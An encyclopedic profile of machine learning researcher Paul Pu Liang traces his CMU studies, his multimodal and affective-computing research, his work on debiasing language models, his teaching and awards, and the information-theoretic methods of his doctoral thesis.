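# Paul Pu Liang: career from Carnegie Mellon student to MIT assistant professor

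## Training and early research at Carnegie Mellon, 2014 to 2024

Paul Pu Liang is a machine learning researcher who studies how AI systems combine language, vision, sound, touch and other signals. He is an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he divides his time between the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and the Media Lab. According to the Media Lab's biography, *Paul Pu Liang*, he founded and directs its Multisensory Intelligence group. Before MIT, he spent ten years at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, where he earned three consecutive degrees.

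Multimodal machine learning builds models that learn from two or more kinds of signal, or modalities, together, such as text, images, sound, touch or medical sensor readings. Much of Liang's early work applied it to affective computing, the study of systems that recognise or respond to human emotion. Emotion is a natural test case because people express it through words, facial expressions and voice at once.

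Liang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), distinguishes several kinds of interaction between modalities, such as words and tone of voice. In redundancy, two modalities carry the same information (a smile during an obviously funny joke). In uniqueness, only one modality has the information. In synergy, the modalities together carry information that neither carries alone. For example, if someone says "What a lovely meeting" sarcastically in a flat voice, the words alone are cheerful and the voice alone could simply be tired. Separate models of the words and the voice could each be accurate and still miss the sarcasm, because it lies in the mismatch between the two.

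### Degrees and advisers

Liang's CV lists a BS in computer science and neural computation from 2014 to 2017, an MS in machine learning from 2017 to 2018, and a PhD in machine learning from 2018 to 2024. MIT's biography lists the same degrees without dates, so the CV is the only source for the years of the first two. His PhD thesis is dated May 2024. As an undergraduate he worked with Roni Rosenfeld, Ryan Tibshirani and Tai Sing Lee. His master's thesis, *Computational Modeling of Human Multimodal Language*, is about how words, facial expression and tone of voice combine when a person speaks, which is also the subject of his first papers. By the end of 2018 he was an author on eight conference papers.

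Louis-Philippe Morency and Ruslan Salakhutdinov jointly supervised Liang's doctorate. Morency's laboratory at CMU builds computational models of verbal and nonverbal human communication. Salakhutdinov is a deep learning researcher in the university's Machine Learning Department. In his thesis acknowledgments, Liang credits Morency with mentoring him in how to brainstorm at the whiteboard, carry out an idea, write and speak about it, find good names for problems and models, and draw technical concepts. He credits Salakhutdinov with an eye for problems that matter in practice and a recent push towards multimodal agents that interact with their surroundings. Manuel Blum, Lenore Blum and Trevor Darrell were the other members of his thesis committee.

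Liang also did five research stays outside the university. MIT's biography lists the four at companies but omits the one at Riken, a Japanese research institute that he thanks in his thesis. The dates of the stays come only from his CV.

| Period | Place | Hosts | What Liang says he took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2018 | Riken AI Project | Makoto Yamada, Qibin Zhao, Masashi Sugiyama | Tensors and kernels for multimodal learning |
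| Summer 2019 | Google Research | Manzil Zaheer, Yuan Wang, Amr Ahmed | Staying with one problem; fundamental and practical machine learning |
| Spring 2020 | Nvidia AI | Yuke Zhu, Anima Anandkumar, Sanja Fidler | Multisensor robotics, AI for science, vision-language models |
| Summer 2020 | Facebook AI Research | Brandon Amos, Tim Rocktäschel, Ed Grefenstette | Optimisation, control, reinforcement learning |
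| Summer 2021 | DeepMind | Dani Yogatama, Aida Nematzadeh, Lisa Hendricks | Training large multimodal models |

Some of these stays are reflected in his publications. Zhao, for instance, is a co-author of a 2019 paper on recordings with missing or noisy modalities. It is based on the idea that speech, face and voice usually change together over time, so a few underlying patterns explain most of a clean recording. This means that the array of numbers representing the recording has low rank. Noise breaks the correlations and raises the rank. Liang and his co-authors therefore added a penalty on an upper bound of the rank during training, which pushes the model towards the cleaner signal.

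### Reading emotion and social situations

The thesis covers only part of Liang's work as a student. He lists the rest in a short section on other contributions, and much of it concerns people on video.

His first paper, from 2017, was on multimodal sentiment analysis, the task of judging from words, face and voice how positive or negative a speaker is. The model combined all three at each spoken word. A gate could shut out the sound or the picture when it was noisy, and an attention mechanism gave more weight to the most important moments. Liang reports that both parts helped because the audio and visual signals were noisy.

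Researchers needed more varied data to build better models. CMU-MOSEI, which Amir Zadeh, Liang and colleagues released in 2018, contains 23,500 video segments labeled for sentiment and emotion, from 1,000 speakers on 250 topics. The number of speakers matters as much as the number of clips, because a model trained on a few dozen people can appear to recognize emotion when it has only learned their personal habits, and then fail on new speakers. Liang describes CMU-MOSEI as the largest dataset of its kind at its release. It was the basis of two workshop challenges, in 2018 and 2020, and became a standard benchmark, a fixed set of data and tasks on which researchers compare models.

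Knowing a person's habits also helps in recognizing their emotions. Some people have naturally furrowed brows, and a model that treats every furrowed brow as a sign of anger will misjudge them repeatedly. In another 2018 paper, Liang, Zadeh and Morency described a model with two parts. One estimated emotion directly from signals nearly everyone shares, such as the open mouth and raised eyebrows of surprise. The other compared two recorded segments of the same person and judged whether an emotion had grown stronger or weaker. Liang reports that combining them gave the best results at the time on audio-visual emotion recognition.

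Social-IQ (2019), again with Zadeh as first author, moved from labelling emotions to answering questions about social life. It has 1,250 videos of natural social situations, 7,500 questions about them, and 52,500 correct and incorrect answers. Annotators also marked how complex each question and answer was. People answered with 95.08% accuracy, while the best models of 2019 struggled. The main change was the use of open questions, such as why someone went quiet, which a model has to answer by connecting what several people said and did instead of giving a number for an emotion.

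### Mood from adolescents' phones

The mood study, which Liang and Terrance Liu led as joint first authors in 2021, applied the same ideas in a clinical setting. The team worked with psychiatrists and psychologists from the University of Pittsburgh, Columbia University and the University of Oregon to study phone data from adolescents at high risk of suicidal behaviour. The modalities were the characters and words the adolescents typed, the timing of their keystrokes, and the apps they used. The team aimed to predict each person's daily mood from data that a phone can collect without a clinic visit.

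Both the typed text and its combination with the other signals predicted daily mood. Liang's research statement, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (also the title of his thesis), gives an example of what the models detected from typing speed, which a transcript of the messages would not record. Participants typed words like "love", "thank" and "haha" faster when their mood was positive, and "don't" and "talk" more slowly when it was negative.

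The models were trained only to predict mood, but their internal representations often also revealed which user the data came from. This is not very surprising, since typing rhythm and favourite apps vary from person to person, but it is a serious problem when the users are vulnerable teenagers. Removing names from the data does not solve it, so the team tested ways to obscure identity in the representations while keeping the information about mood. Liang reports that this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

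In an earlier project, Liang, Liu and colleagues had taken a different approach to privacy, using federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends only updates to the model's parameters, so the raw data stay on the device. The team gave each device a small personal model that turns its data into a compact representation, and shared only a global model that takes these representations as input. The global model could then be smaller, which reduced communication, and each personal model could adapt to its user. They tested the method on tasks that included predicting mood from phone data.

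In the research statement he wrote to seek a faculty post, Liang says that his mood-prediction methods "now aid mental health practitioners in their treatment". That claim rests on his own account. The finding that phone data carry information about mood is better supported, but it does not by itself show that patients do better when a clinician has the prediction.

### Social bias in language models

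Two papers from 2020 and 2021 deal only with text. They are about debiasing, which means changing a model or its representations to reduce stereotyped associations with social groups. Both date from the time of BERT and GPT-2, language models that are now very old, and are mainly of historical interest.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, worked on sentence encoders, models such as BERT that turn a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. In BERT, sentences about science lay closer to sentences about men, and sentences about art closer to sentences about women. Retraining such a model took weeks on hundreds of machines, so the team looked for a correction to apply afterwards. Their method, SENT-DEBIAS, has four steps:

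1. List words that differ only in the attribute at issue, such as "he" and "she", or "church", "mosque" and "synagogue".
2. Find real sentences that contain those words, in sources from Wikipedia and Reddit to television dialogue, and swap the words to make matching sentences.
3. Encode all these sentences and use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to estimate a "bias subspace".
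4. For any new sentence vector h, subtract the part that lies in that subspace: ĥ = h − Σⱼ⟨h, vⱼ⟩vⱼ, where the vⱼ are the subspace's directions.

The measure was an association test that compares how close, for example, career and family words are to male and female words. A score of zero means no difference. Over six gender tests, BERT's average effect size fell from 0.354 to 0.256. With stock phrases like "This is a …" in place of real sentences, it fell only to 0.298, which supports the choice of step 2. On one of the career-and-family tests, however, the association grew and reversed direction, from +0.108 to −0.437. BERT's accuracy also fell from 92.7 to 89.1 on a sentiment task, and by smaller amounts on two other language tasks.

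Liang and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. Their tests can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent. The method also removes gender from sentences where it is a legitimate part of the meaning, such as "she gave birth to me", because nobody can list every such sentence.

Bias is harder to remove when a model generates text, because it can enter at every word. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021), Liang, Wu and colleagues distinguished local bias, a shift in the probabilities of the next word when "he" becomes "she" in the prompt, from global bias, a difference in the tone of the whole sentence that follows. They also pointed out that, given "The man performing surgery is a …", a fair model should drop the link between "man" and "doctor" but keep the link between "surgery" and "doctor".

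Their method, A-INLP, builds on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced in 2020. INLP trains a simple classifier to guess gender from a vector, then removes from the vector everything the classifier used, and repeats. A-INLP applies the resulting projection to GPT-2's representation of the text so far, each time the model is about to choose a word. It then mixes the corrected prediction p̂ with GPT-2's original prediction p*:

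p = α·p̂ + (1 − α)·p*

The weight α can change from word to word. It rises when the method has marked many of the likely next words as sensitive, so the correction acts mainly where a stereotype could plausibly appear. When α is always 1, the method is the same as plain INLP, which was the fairest setting in the team's experiments but degraded the text the most.

One test used StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model rates a stereotyped continuation as more likely than one that defies the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. On religion, A-INLP brought GPT-2's score from 58.02 to 54.57 or 49.98, depending on how long the team trained the projection, with no loss in the benchmark's measure of language ability. Human raters saw much less change, with the average fairness rating for religion rising from 3.93 to 4.00 on a five-point scale. The effect was clearer in a comparison of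 matched prompts about different groups, where the gap in rated fairness narrowed from 0.74 to 0.59. Liang and colleagues warned that the result did not guarantee safety in real use, and that their definitions reflected one perception of bias among many.

Independent tests have since been mixed. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five methods on four language models, among them SENT-DEBIAS (which they call SentenceDebias) and plain INLP. They did not test A-INLP. The gender results for SENT-DEBIAS show the difficulty:

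| Model | StereoSet score before → after (ideal 50) | Perplexity before → after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 → 59.37 | 4.47 → 4.48 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 → 56.05 | 30.16 → 65.49 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On GPT-2, SENT-DEBIAS gave the best StereoSet score for gender of all five methods, but it also more than doubled the perplexity. A model that chose its answers at random would score a perfect 50 on StereoSet, as Meade and colleagues note, so part of the apparent gain may just reflect a worse model. On BERT, the method barely affected perplexity or the StereoSet score for gender. It did better on the kind of association test Liang's team had used, where the average gender effect fell from 0.620 to 0.434. For race, BERT's StereoSet score got slightly worse.

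Plain INLP showed the same tension, raising GPT-2's perplexity from 30.16 to 42.53. A-INLP's variable weight was meant to limit that loss, so the survey supports the reason for A-INLP but doesn't show whether it works. Meade and colleagues also doubted the benchmarks they used. One had only 105 examples on religion, and on those SENT-DEBIAS moved GPT-2's score by more than 27 points, past the ideal score.

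*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) raised a different objection. It tested four techniques on ten newer models with between one and seven billion parameters. Two of the techniques share SENT-DEBIAS's basic idea of subtracting a bias direction from the model's internal state, but they are not the same method. The team aimed each technique at one kind of bias, then measured bias across gender, race, religion and profession. The techniques sometimes reduced the target bias, but they frequently made another bias worse or the model less coherent. A study that measures only the target bias would miss these effects. Liang's two papers did measure the effect on language ability, but they did not check whether a correction for gender had changed the model's treatment of religion.

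Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. Many instruct the model, in its prompt, to avoid stereotypes. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such instructions lower bias scores largely because models start to evade the question. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), no prompt-based strategy consistently stopped bias from carrying over from the underlying model to its prompted behaviour. So this weakness is not specific to the projection methods of 2020 and 2021. I would put more weight on the distinctions those earlier papers drew, between local and global bias and between a stereotype and legitimate context, than on their scores.

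Liang claims more for the work in his research statement, where he describes it as part of BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark for language models, and as a tool for checking the safety of systems including ChatGPT and GPT-4. His CV lists him among BIG-Bench's 442 authors. The independent tests mainly concern whether the work succeeds as a remedy, rather than its use as a measuring tool.

### A language for a conscious machine

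Liang's most unusual work from these years is a paper he wrote alone. Later in his doctorate, he worked closely with Manuel and Lenore Blum, two theoretical computer scientists who had proposed the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model of consciousness in which many separate processors communicate with one another. Liang writes that their discussions of AI, consciousness and neuroscience changed how he approaches long-term problems.

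The Blums' model needs a medium for that communication, and *Brainish* (Liang, 2022) sets out what such an inner language would require. Its vocabulary would combine words, images, sounds and sensations. The concept "cat" might appear as the word "kitten" or as many different pictures, and "happiness" as a positive word, a tone of voice or a smile. The semantics of Brainish link the different expressions of a concept, and its syntax governs how small units combine into something like a whole scene. To implement this, Liang proposed an encoder for each modality, a shared space in which related items from different modalities lie close together, and decoders that turn points in that space into predictions or back into words, images and sound.

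He built a simple version and tested it on prediction and retrieval with real images, text and audio. Those tests concern what he calls intelligence. The case for consciousness is conceptual and depends on accepting the Conscious Turing Machine as a good model, which retrieval scores can't settle. The engineering half of the paper is much closer to the rest of his research, since the multimodal models he was building at the time had the same basic design, with encoders feeding a shared representation.

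## Courses, fellowships and student awards, 2018 to 2023

Liang taught during most of his doctorate, mainly multimodal machine learning. He dates his first work as a teaching assistant to 2016, when he was an undergraduate. In 2019 he won his department's Teaching Assistant Award, and that autumn he became head teaching assistant for 11-777, Morency's introductory course on multimodal machine learning, and gave two of its lectures. He gave four more in autumn 2020, when CMU taught the course online and put the recordings on YouTube. From 2022 he shared responsibility for whole courses.

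| Term | Course | Taught with | Liang's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 11-877 Advanced Topics in Multimodal Machine Learning | Louis-Philippe Morency, Amir Zadeh | Co-instructor |
| Autumn 2022 | 11-777 Multimodal Machine Learning | Morency | Co-lecturer, 8 lectures |
| Spring 2023 | 11-877 Advanced Topics | Morency | Co-instructor |
| Spring 2023 | 11-866 Artificial Social Intelligence | Morency | Co-instructor |
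| Autumn 2023 | 11-777 Multimodal Machine Learning | Morency | Co-lecturer, 10 lectures |
| Spring 2024 | 11-877 Advanced Topics | Daniel Fried | Co-instructor |

The course pages confirm the terms and the teachers, but the lecture counts come only from Liang's CV. Morency's opening slides for autumn 2023, *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Morency, 2023), also list Liang as co-lecturer for autumn 2021. But Morency's 2021 slides, which have the same title, list a teaching team without him, and Liang's CV does not list that term.

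### Three principles and six challenges

The courses share a framework with *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field by Liang, Zadeh and Morency. The framework starts from three principles, the first of which is that modalities are heterogeneous, meaning that they differ in form and quality. For example, words come in separate units while sound is a continuous signal, and a typing error is a different kind of noise from a blocked camera. Some modalities differ more than others. Two photographs from the same camera are nearly alike, texts in two languages differ more, and a text and a picture differ more still.

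Modalities are also connected, because they often share information, as the word "laptop" does with a picture of one. And they interact, which means that using them together for a task can produce a new response. The interaction depends on the question, even when the data and their connections stay the same. Morency (2022), in *Multimodal Machine Learning*, shows this with a photograph of a teacup beside a laptop and a caption describing the scene. If the question is whether the scene is indoors, the photograph and the caption both indicate yes. If the question is whether it is a living room, one indicates yes and the other indicates a study, so a model has to resolve the disagreement.

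Liang and his co-authors derived six technical challenges from these principles. A single video can illustrate all six. Suppose a camera records the speaker from the previous section rolling her eyes as she sarcastically says, "What a lovely meeting."

Representation means turning the words, voice and picture into numbers that a model can use. The model can merge them into one representation (fusion). It can keep them separate but place related items close together (coordination), or split them into more parts, such as what the face and voice share and what only one of them carries (fission). The simplest kind of fusion just adds the inputs, each with a learned weight:

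z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ be how positive the words are, x₂ how flat the voice is, and z the predicted feeling. More cheerful words then always raise z by the same amount, w₁ per unit, whatever the voice is doing. That cannot capture sarcasm. Multiplicative fusion adds a cross term:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂

Now each extra unit of cheerfulness changes z by w₁ + w₃x₂. If w₃ is negative and the voice is flat enough, more cheerful words make the predicted feeling worse, as in sarcasm. Higher-order versions can capture more complicated combinations, but their size grows exponentially with the number of modalities.

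Alignment means working out which parts belong together. The eye-roll might go with "lovely" or with the whole sentence, and it may begin before she speaks. Some gestures match no word. Reasoning combines the evidence in several steps. Her words are praise, but her face contradicts them. We know from outside the video that people seldom roll their eyes at something they enjoyed, so she probably disliked the meeting.

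Generation produces new text, sound or images. A model might summarise the clip, write a description of it for a blind person, or create a new clip in which words, voice and face fit together. Transference uses one modality to help with another. For example, a model could learn from the full video and later do better on phone calls, where it has only the voice.

Quantification is the study of what the data contain and what a model has learned from them. One could check whether the model's answer changes when the eye-roll is missing. This is useful because a model built to combine modalities may not combine them. Liang and colleagues cite work by Hessel and Lee showing that complex fusion models do not necessarily learn interactions beyond simple addition.

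The list revised an older one from a survey Morency had written with Tadas Baltrušaitis and Chaitanya Ahuja. Morency was still teaching the older list's five challenges in 2021: representation, alignment, translation, fusion and co-learning. In the new list, fusion falls under representation, translation under generation, and co-learning under transference. Reasoning and quantification are new, and quantification became a large part of Liang's research. Liang opens his thesis with the same three principles and six challenges.

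The challenges overlap. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to place matching pairs close together, appears in the survey under both representation and alignment. The framework is more useful as a checklist for planning a project than as a way to sort methods, and the students mostly used it for planning.

### What the students did

11-777 is a Carnegie Mellon University lecture course for graduate students who already know some machine learning. The lectures in its autumn 2023 syllabus, *Multimodal Machine Learning*, run from representation in September to quantification in November. A team project counted for 72% of the grade, lecture participation for 16% and reading for 12%.

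For each of six reading assignments, students chose one research paper and summarised it for a study group of eight to ten. They then read the others' summaries and wrote short comparisons with their own paper. The participation mark came mainly from a form on which students summarised each half-hour of the lecture, due the day the lecture was given.

The project took the whole term. Teams of three to five picked a dataset with at least two modalities, preferably language and vision. They reviewed earlier research, analysed each modality separately, and by the midterm had to run the best existing models and study their errors. They tried their own ideas only in the final stage, which lasted about six weeks and was worth 30% of the grade. According to the syllabus, "better accuracy results will not mean better course grade." That seems sensible, since a new idea will often perform worse than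 a well-tuned existing model after only six weeks of work.

11-877 is a follow-on to 11-777, and students needed to have taken that course or done equivalent research. Discussion replaced most of the lecturing. In a typical class, as described in *Advanced Topics in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Morency and Liang, 2023), students first spent about 15 minutes presenting extra papers they had found and answering questions about the required ones. They then split into two groups of eight to ten, each with an instructor, and discussed set questions for about an hour. Reading and discussion each counted for 40% of the grade, and taking turns leading the reading or writing up the discussion counted for the other 20%.

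Students could choose to do a research project, which doubled their credits and counted for half their grade. The suggested topics for 2023 were close to Liang's own research. One was formal measures of redundancy, uniqueness and synergy. Liang published a paper on these measures that year, with Yun Cheng, the course's teaching assistant, as second author.

The content of 11-877 changed quickly. In spring 2022, Carnegie Mellon University scheduled one week on pretraining, in which a model learns from broad data before being adapted to a task. Students debated whether this was the way to build general AI. Other weeks dealt with the brain, memory, biased datasets and the ethics of generated media. Two years later, Carnegie Mellon University's *Advanced Topics in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2024) devoted three weeks to multimodal large language models, including their training data, fine-tuning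 and use as generators, and three more to reasoning, physical agents and interaction with people. Each of the first three weeks of readings matched one of the three principles.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2023) describes the third course, a seminar new that year on building AI that can perceive people's social cues and intentions and take part in social life. The course drew on psychology and computer science. It began with what social intelligence is and whether it can be measured separately from general intelligence, then moved on to chatbots, robots and models that analyze video of people.

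The weekly questions that Carnegie Mellon University posted often cast doubt on current methods, including the instructors' own. One was whether question answering is the right way to test social understanding. Social-IQ, which Liang and Morency had helped to create, tests it that way. Another question was how designers can build trust in artificial social agents without deceiving users.

Students took turns writing up the discussions, and Liang edited at least some of their synopses for the public course site. After he left, Morency brought the course back in spring 2026 with Leena Mathur, one of Liang's co-authors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) announces more material on computational models of social intelligence.

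### Tutorials and a course in Dakar

Liang and Morency also taught the framework in tutorials at CVPR (computer vision) and NAACL (language processing) in 2022, and at ICML (machine learning) and ICMI (multimodal interaction) in 2023. The CVPR tutorial lasted six hours, and its organisers put attendance at 100 to 150. *Tutorial on Multimodal Machine Learning* (Morency, Liang and Zadeh, 2022) outlines the three-hour NAACL version, with 30 minutes for representation and 15 for generation, which gets the least time of the six challenges. The tutorial also covered risks that increase when a system records people in several ways at once, such as loss of privacy and social bias learned from faces and voices as well as words.

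In summer 2023 Liang designed and taught a week-long course on multimodal AI in Dakar, Senegal, for the African Masters of Machine Intelligence, a graduate programme. His CV is the only source for the course. The teaching may have led to research. He lists three students from the programme among those he advised, and in 2024 he published a paper on Amharic speech recognition with one of them, Samuael Adnew.

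### The Perlis award

Liang received the Alan J. Perlis Graduate Student Teaching Award, named after the first head of CMU's computer science department, in 2023. The reasons for the award come from his own biographies, which differ slightly. In his 2024 CV, he links it to his multimodal courses and to advising students around the world on research. In a biography for a University of Chicago programme, he mentions workshops and tutorials as well as courses. In a later CV, he says he received it for developing new courses.

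These accounts are compatible. Liang had helped create two courses, 11-877 and 11-866, by the spring of that year. His 2024 CV names 36 students he advised, including his co-authors Irene Li, Chiyu Wu and Terrance Liu.

### Fellowships

Four fellowships supported Liang in the second half of his doctorate:

| Fellowship | Year | Sum | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook PhD Fellowship | 2021 | $200,000 over two years | 26 of 2,100 applicants worldwide |
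| Center for Machine Learning and Health Fellowship | 2021 | $100,000 for one year | 10 recipients from CMU |
| Waibel Presidential Fellowship | 2023 | $100,000 for one year | 1 recipient from CMU |
| Siebel Scholars Award | 2023 | $35,000 | 80 recipients worldwide |

All the award amounts and selectivity figures come from Liang's CV. Siebel Scholars confirms his award and lists him in the class of 2024, but gives no amount. The Facebook fellowship is the only one with a known number of applicants, which gives an acceptance rate of about 1.2%. The other figures count only the winners, so they are little help in judging how competitive those awards were.

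According to his CV, in 2018 Liang received an honourable mention from the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship programme and declined a $100,000 fellowship from Princeton. He also attended or was invited to two selective gatherings for young researchers, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in 2022 and Rising Stars in Data Science in 2023.

### How many best paper awards?

Several of Liang's biographies, including the one on the Siebel Scholars site, credit him with three best paper awards. His itemised CV supports three honours for papers, but none of them is a best paper award:

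- an honourable mention for best paper at ICMI in 2017, for his first paper, on sentiment analysis
- a distinguished student paper award at a 2019 workshop on federated learning, for the method that gives each device a small personal model
- a nomination for best paper at a 2022 workshop on learning with human feedback, for a paper on controlling language models, with Xiang Fan as first author

The second and third came from workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rather than its main programme. The short biography at the top of his 2024 CV lists "3 best paper/honorable mention awards", which is more accurate than the later CV's "3 best paper awards". His biography in the 2022 NAACL tutorial, written before the nomination, gives the exact names of the other two honours.

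## The doctoral thesis, 2024

Liang finished his thesis, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, in CMU's Machine Learning Department in May 2024. His advisers, Morency and Salakhutdinov, co-chaired the committee. The thesis won the School of Computer Science's distinguished dissertation award. MIT Technology Review's 2026 speaker biography, *Paul Liang*, also mentions the award.

In his research statement, Liang says his goal is to understand the principles of multisensory intelligence in order to design practical systems. The thesis has a part for each half of that goal. After a survey chapter on the three principles and six challenges he had been teaching, the first part covers measuring how modalities combine, and the second covers building models that can handle many modalities. Most chapters adapt papers he wrote with others.

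### Splitting information into four parts

A bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits that one thing reveals on average about another. Suppose X₁ is a speaker's words, X₂ is her tone of voice, and Y is whether she is being sarcastic. Liang splits what the words and voice together reveal about Y into redundancy (R), the information unique to each modality (U₁ and U₂) and synergy (S):

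I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Ordinary information theory can't determine these four numbers because it gives only three equations, for the information in the words alone (R + U₁), in the voice alone (R + U₂) and in both together. Earlier researchers often measured shared information with a three-way quantity, I(X₁;X₂;Y) = I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|Y), where the bar means "once Y is known". But this equals R − S, so it can be negative, or zero even when R and S are both large.

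Liang therefore uses partial information decomposition, an existing framework, with a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. The idea is that redundancy and uniqueness should depend only on how each modality relates to the answer by itself. Let p be the real distribution of the data. Now consider every distribution q that keeps the relation between X₁ and Y and the relation between X₂ and Y, but may pair the two modalities differently. Over all such q:

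- R = max I_q(X₁;X₂;Y)
- U₁ = min I_q(X₁;Y|X₂)
- U₂ = min I_q(X₂;Y|X₁)
- S = I_p(X₁,X₂;Y) − min I_q(X₁,X₂;Y)

Synergy is thus the information that disappears when the least informative pairing replaces the real one.

In the first of two small examples, X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (XOR). Together they determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. Knowing only one of them leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. One permitted q therefore makes all three variables independent, and under that q the two modalities carry no information about Y. So S = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the other three parts are zero. The older three-way measure would give −1.

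In the second case, X₁ is a coin flip, and X₂ and Y are copies of it. The total is again 1 bit. Each modality always equals Y, so every permitted q keeps all three equal, and the only such distribution is the original. That gives S = 1 − 1 = 0. Neither modality adds anything once the other is known, so U₁ and U₂ are zero too. Redundancy is R = I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Most tasks are mixed. If Y is 1 only when both coins show 1 (AND), the total is 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 are redundancy and 0.5 are synergy.

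The AND case also illustrates the main objection to the method, that rival definitions exist. A split with no redundancy, 0.31 bits unique to each coin and 0.19 bits of synergy would satisfy the same three equations. Liang accepts that other definitions are valid, but prefers this one because some of the others overestimate or underestimate interactions, or give negative amounts. That preference is reasonable, but a synergy score still depends on the definition chosen.

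The score also depends on how the data are represented. In one experiment, Liang and his co-authors described the same points first by horizontal and vertical position, then by angle and distance. The total information stayed the same, but angle and distance had no redundancy.

### Estimating the parts from real data

Searching through every permitted q is easy for coins but hard for video. The thesis has two estimators for this. The first, CVX, stores a distribution as a table with one cell for each combination of X₁, X₂ and Y, and uses convex optimisation, which can reliably find the best table. The method is exact, but it only works up to about 100 possible values for each variable. Continuous data such as sound must first go into bins or clusters, which loses detail.

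The second, BATCH, can handle continuous and complicated data, but its answer is approximate. Neural networks fill in the table for a small batch of examples at a time. Sinkhorn's algorithm rescales the rows and columns until they match the predictions of classifiers trained on each modality alone. Training then adjusts the networks to maximise the expression for R.

Both estimators are exact for XOR and AND but much less accurate on harder artificial data. On one dataset with 0.58 bits of redundancy and nothing else, CVX estimated the redundancy at 0.16 bits and BATCH at 0.29. Redundancy was still the largest part of both estimates, so they are more useful for ranking interactions than for measuring them.

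BATCH gave these results on three real datasets, in bits:

| Dataset | Task | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | Sentiment | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MUStARD | Sarcasm | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| MIMIC | Death and disease in intensive care | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 |

Sarcasm is mostly synergy, as the theory suggests. Sentiment in CMU-MOSEI depends mainly on the words (U₁).

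These estimates can't be checked against true values, so the team asked people to rate the interactions in 50 examples from each of six datasets. The raters' largest interaction matched the estimators' on four of the six. On the humour and sarcasm datasets, the estimators' largest interaction was the raters' second largest. The estimates also vary within the thesis. A later chapter gives the synergy in MUStARD as 0.44 bits. It gives the synergy in a dataset of app screens as 1.02 bits, compared with 0.34 earlier in the thesis.

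### What the measurements predict

The same method can show what a trained model has learned if the model's predictions replace the correct answers. On average, ten kinds of model captured 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of unique information and 0.21 of synergy. Liang concludes that synergy is the hardest to learn.

The team then removed one modality at a time. The drop in performance had a correlation of 0.8 with the unique information the model had drawn from the missing modality. Synergy helps explain why some models did badly even when that information was close to zero. In those cases, the drop had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and only 0.01 with redundancy. This makes sense because the remaining modality still carries the redundant information, while synergistic information requires both.

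The team also tested whether the decomposition could help someone choose a model. For each new dataset, they found the most similar of ten artificial datasets, judged by the relative sizes of the four parts, and took the three models that had done best on that artificial dataset. On five new artificial datasets and six real ones, this method reached 95% to 100% of the best model's performance, with the lowest result, 95.15%, on the sarcasm dataset.

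Those percentages may overstate the method's strength, because models often score close together. In the thesis's benchmark results for MIMIC, the best model using only one modality scored 76.7%, which is 98% of the 78.2% scored by the best model overall. A comparison with three randomly chosen models would show how much the method adds.

The decomposition can also suggest which data are worth collecting. In 479 cases of lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, the genetic data carried noticeable information about survival, but the tissue images added almost nothing. In 209 cases of pancreatic cancer, the largest part of the information was synergy between the two, at 0.15 bits. In the mood study, typed text and keystroke timing had 0.40 bits of synergy, although that dataset had only 844 samples from 17 adolescents.

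### Three tools built on the theory

FactorCL is a training method for data in which each modality carries information the others lack. Standard contrastive learning keeps mainly what the modalities share, so FactorCL learns separate representations for shared and unique information. With labelled data, it raised accuracy in detecting sarcasm from 52.8% for a standard contrastive method to 69.9%. Without labels, it improved on existing methods by only about two percentage points.

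This chapter returns to the simpler three-way measure, in which "unique" information equals U₁ + S or U₂ + S. That is probably why Liang describes sarcasm as unique information here and as synergy elsewhere.

MultiViz shows which parts of the input influenced a model, how they interacted, and how the model turned them into an answer. People who saw all its displays correctly predicted 81.7% of a model's answers to questions about images, compared with 55.0% for people who saw only the importance of each modality. It also helped the team find a bug in a popular software library, where code had swapped the red and blue channels. As a result, a widely used model for answering questions about images was right only 5.5% of the time on cases involving blue.

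The third tool estimates a range for synergy without labelled examples that contain both modalities. If good models trained on each modality alone often disagree, and unique information can't account for the disagreement, there must be synergy. The ranges are often wide. For CMU-MOSEI, the resulting limits on accuracy were 52% and 107%, while the best real model reached 88%.

### MultiBench

The second part of the thesis begins with MultiBench, a benchmark that puts many multimodal datasets into one format, with shared code for loading data, training and scoring. It covers areas that multimodal researchers had studied less, such as finance, robotics and healthcare, as well as the usual text, images and sound. An accompanying toolkit, MultiZoo, provides 20 existing methods in a common form.

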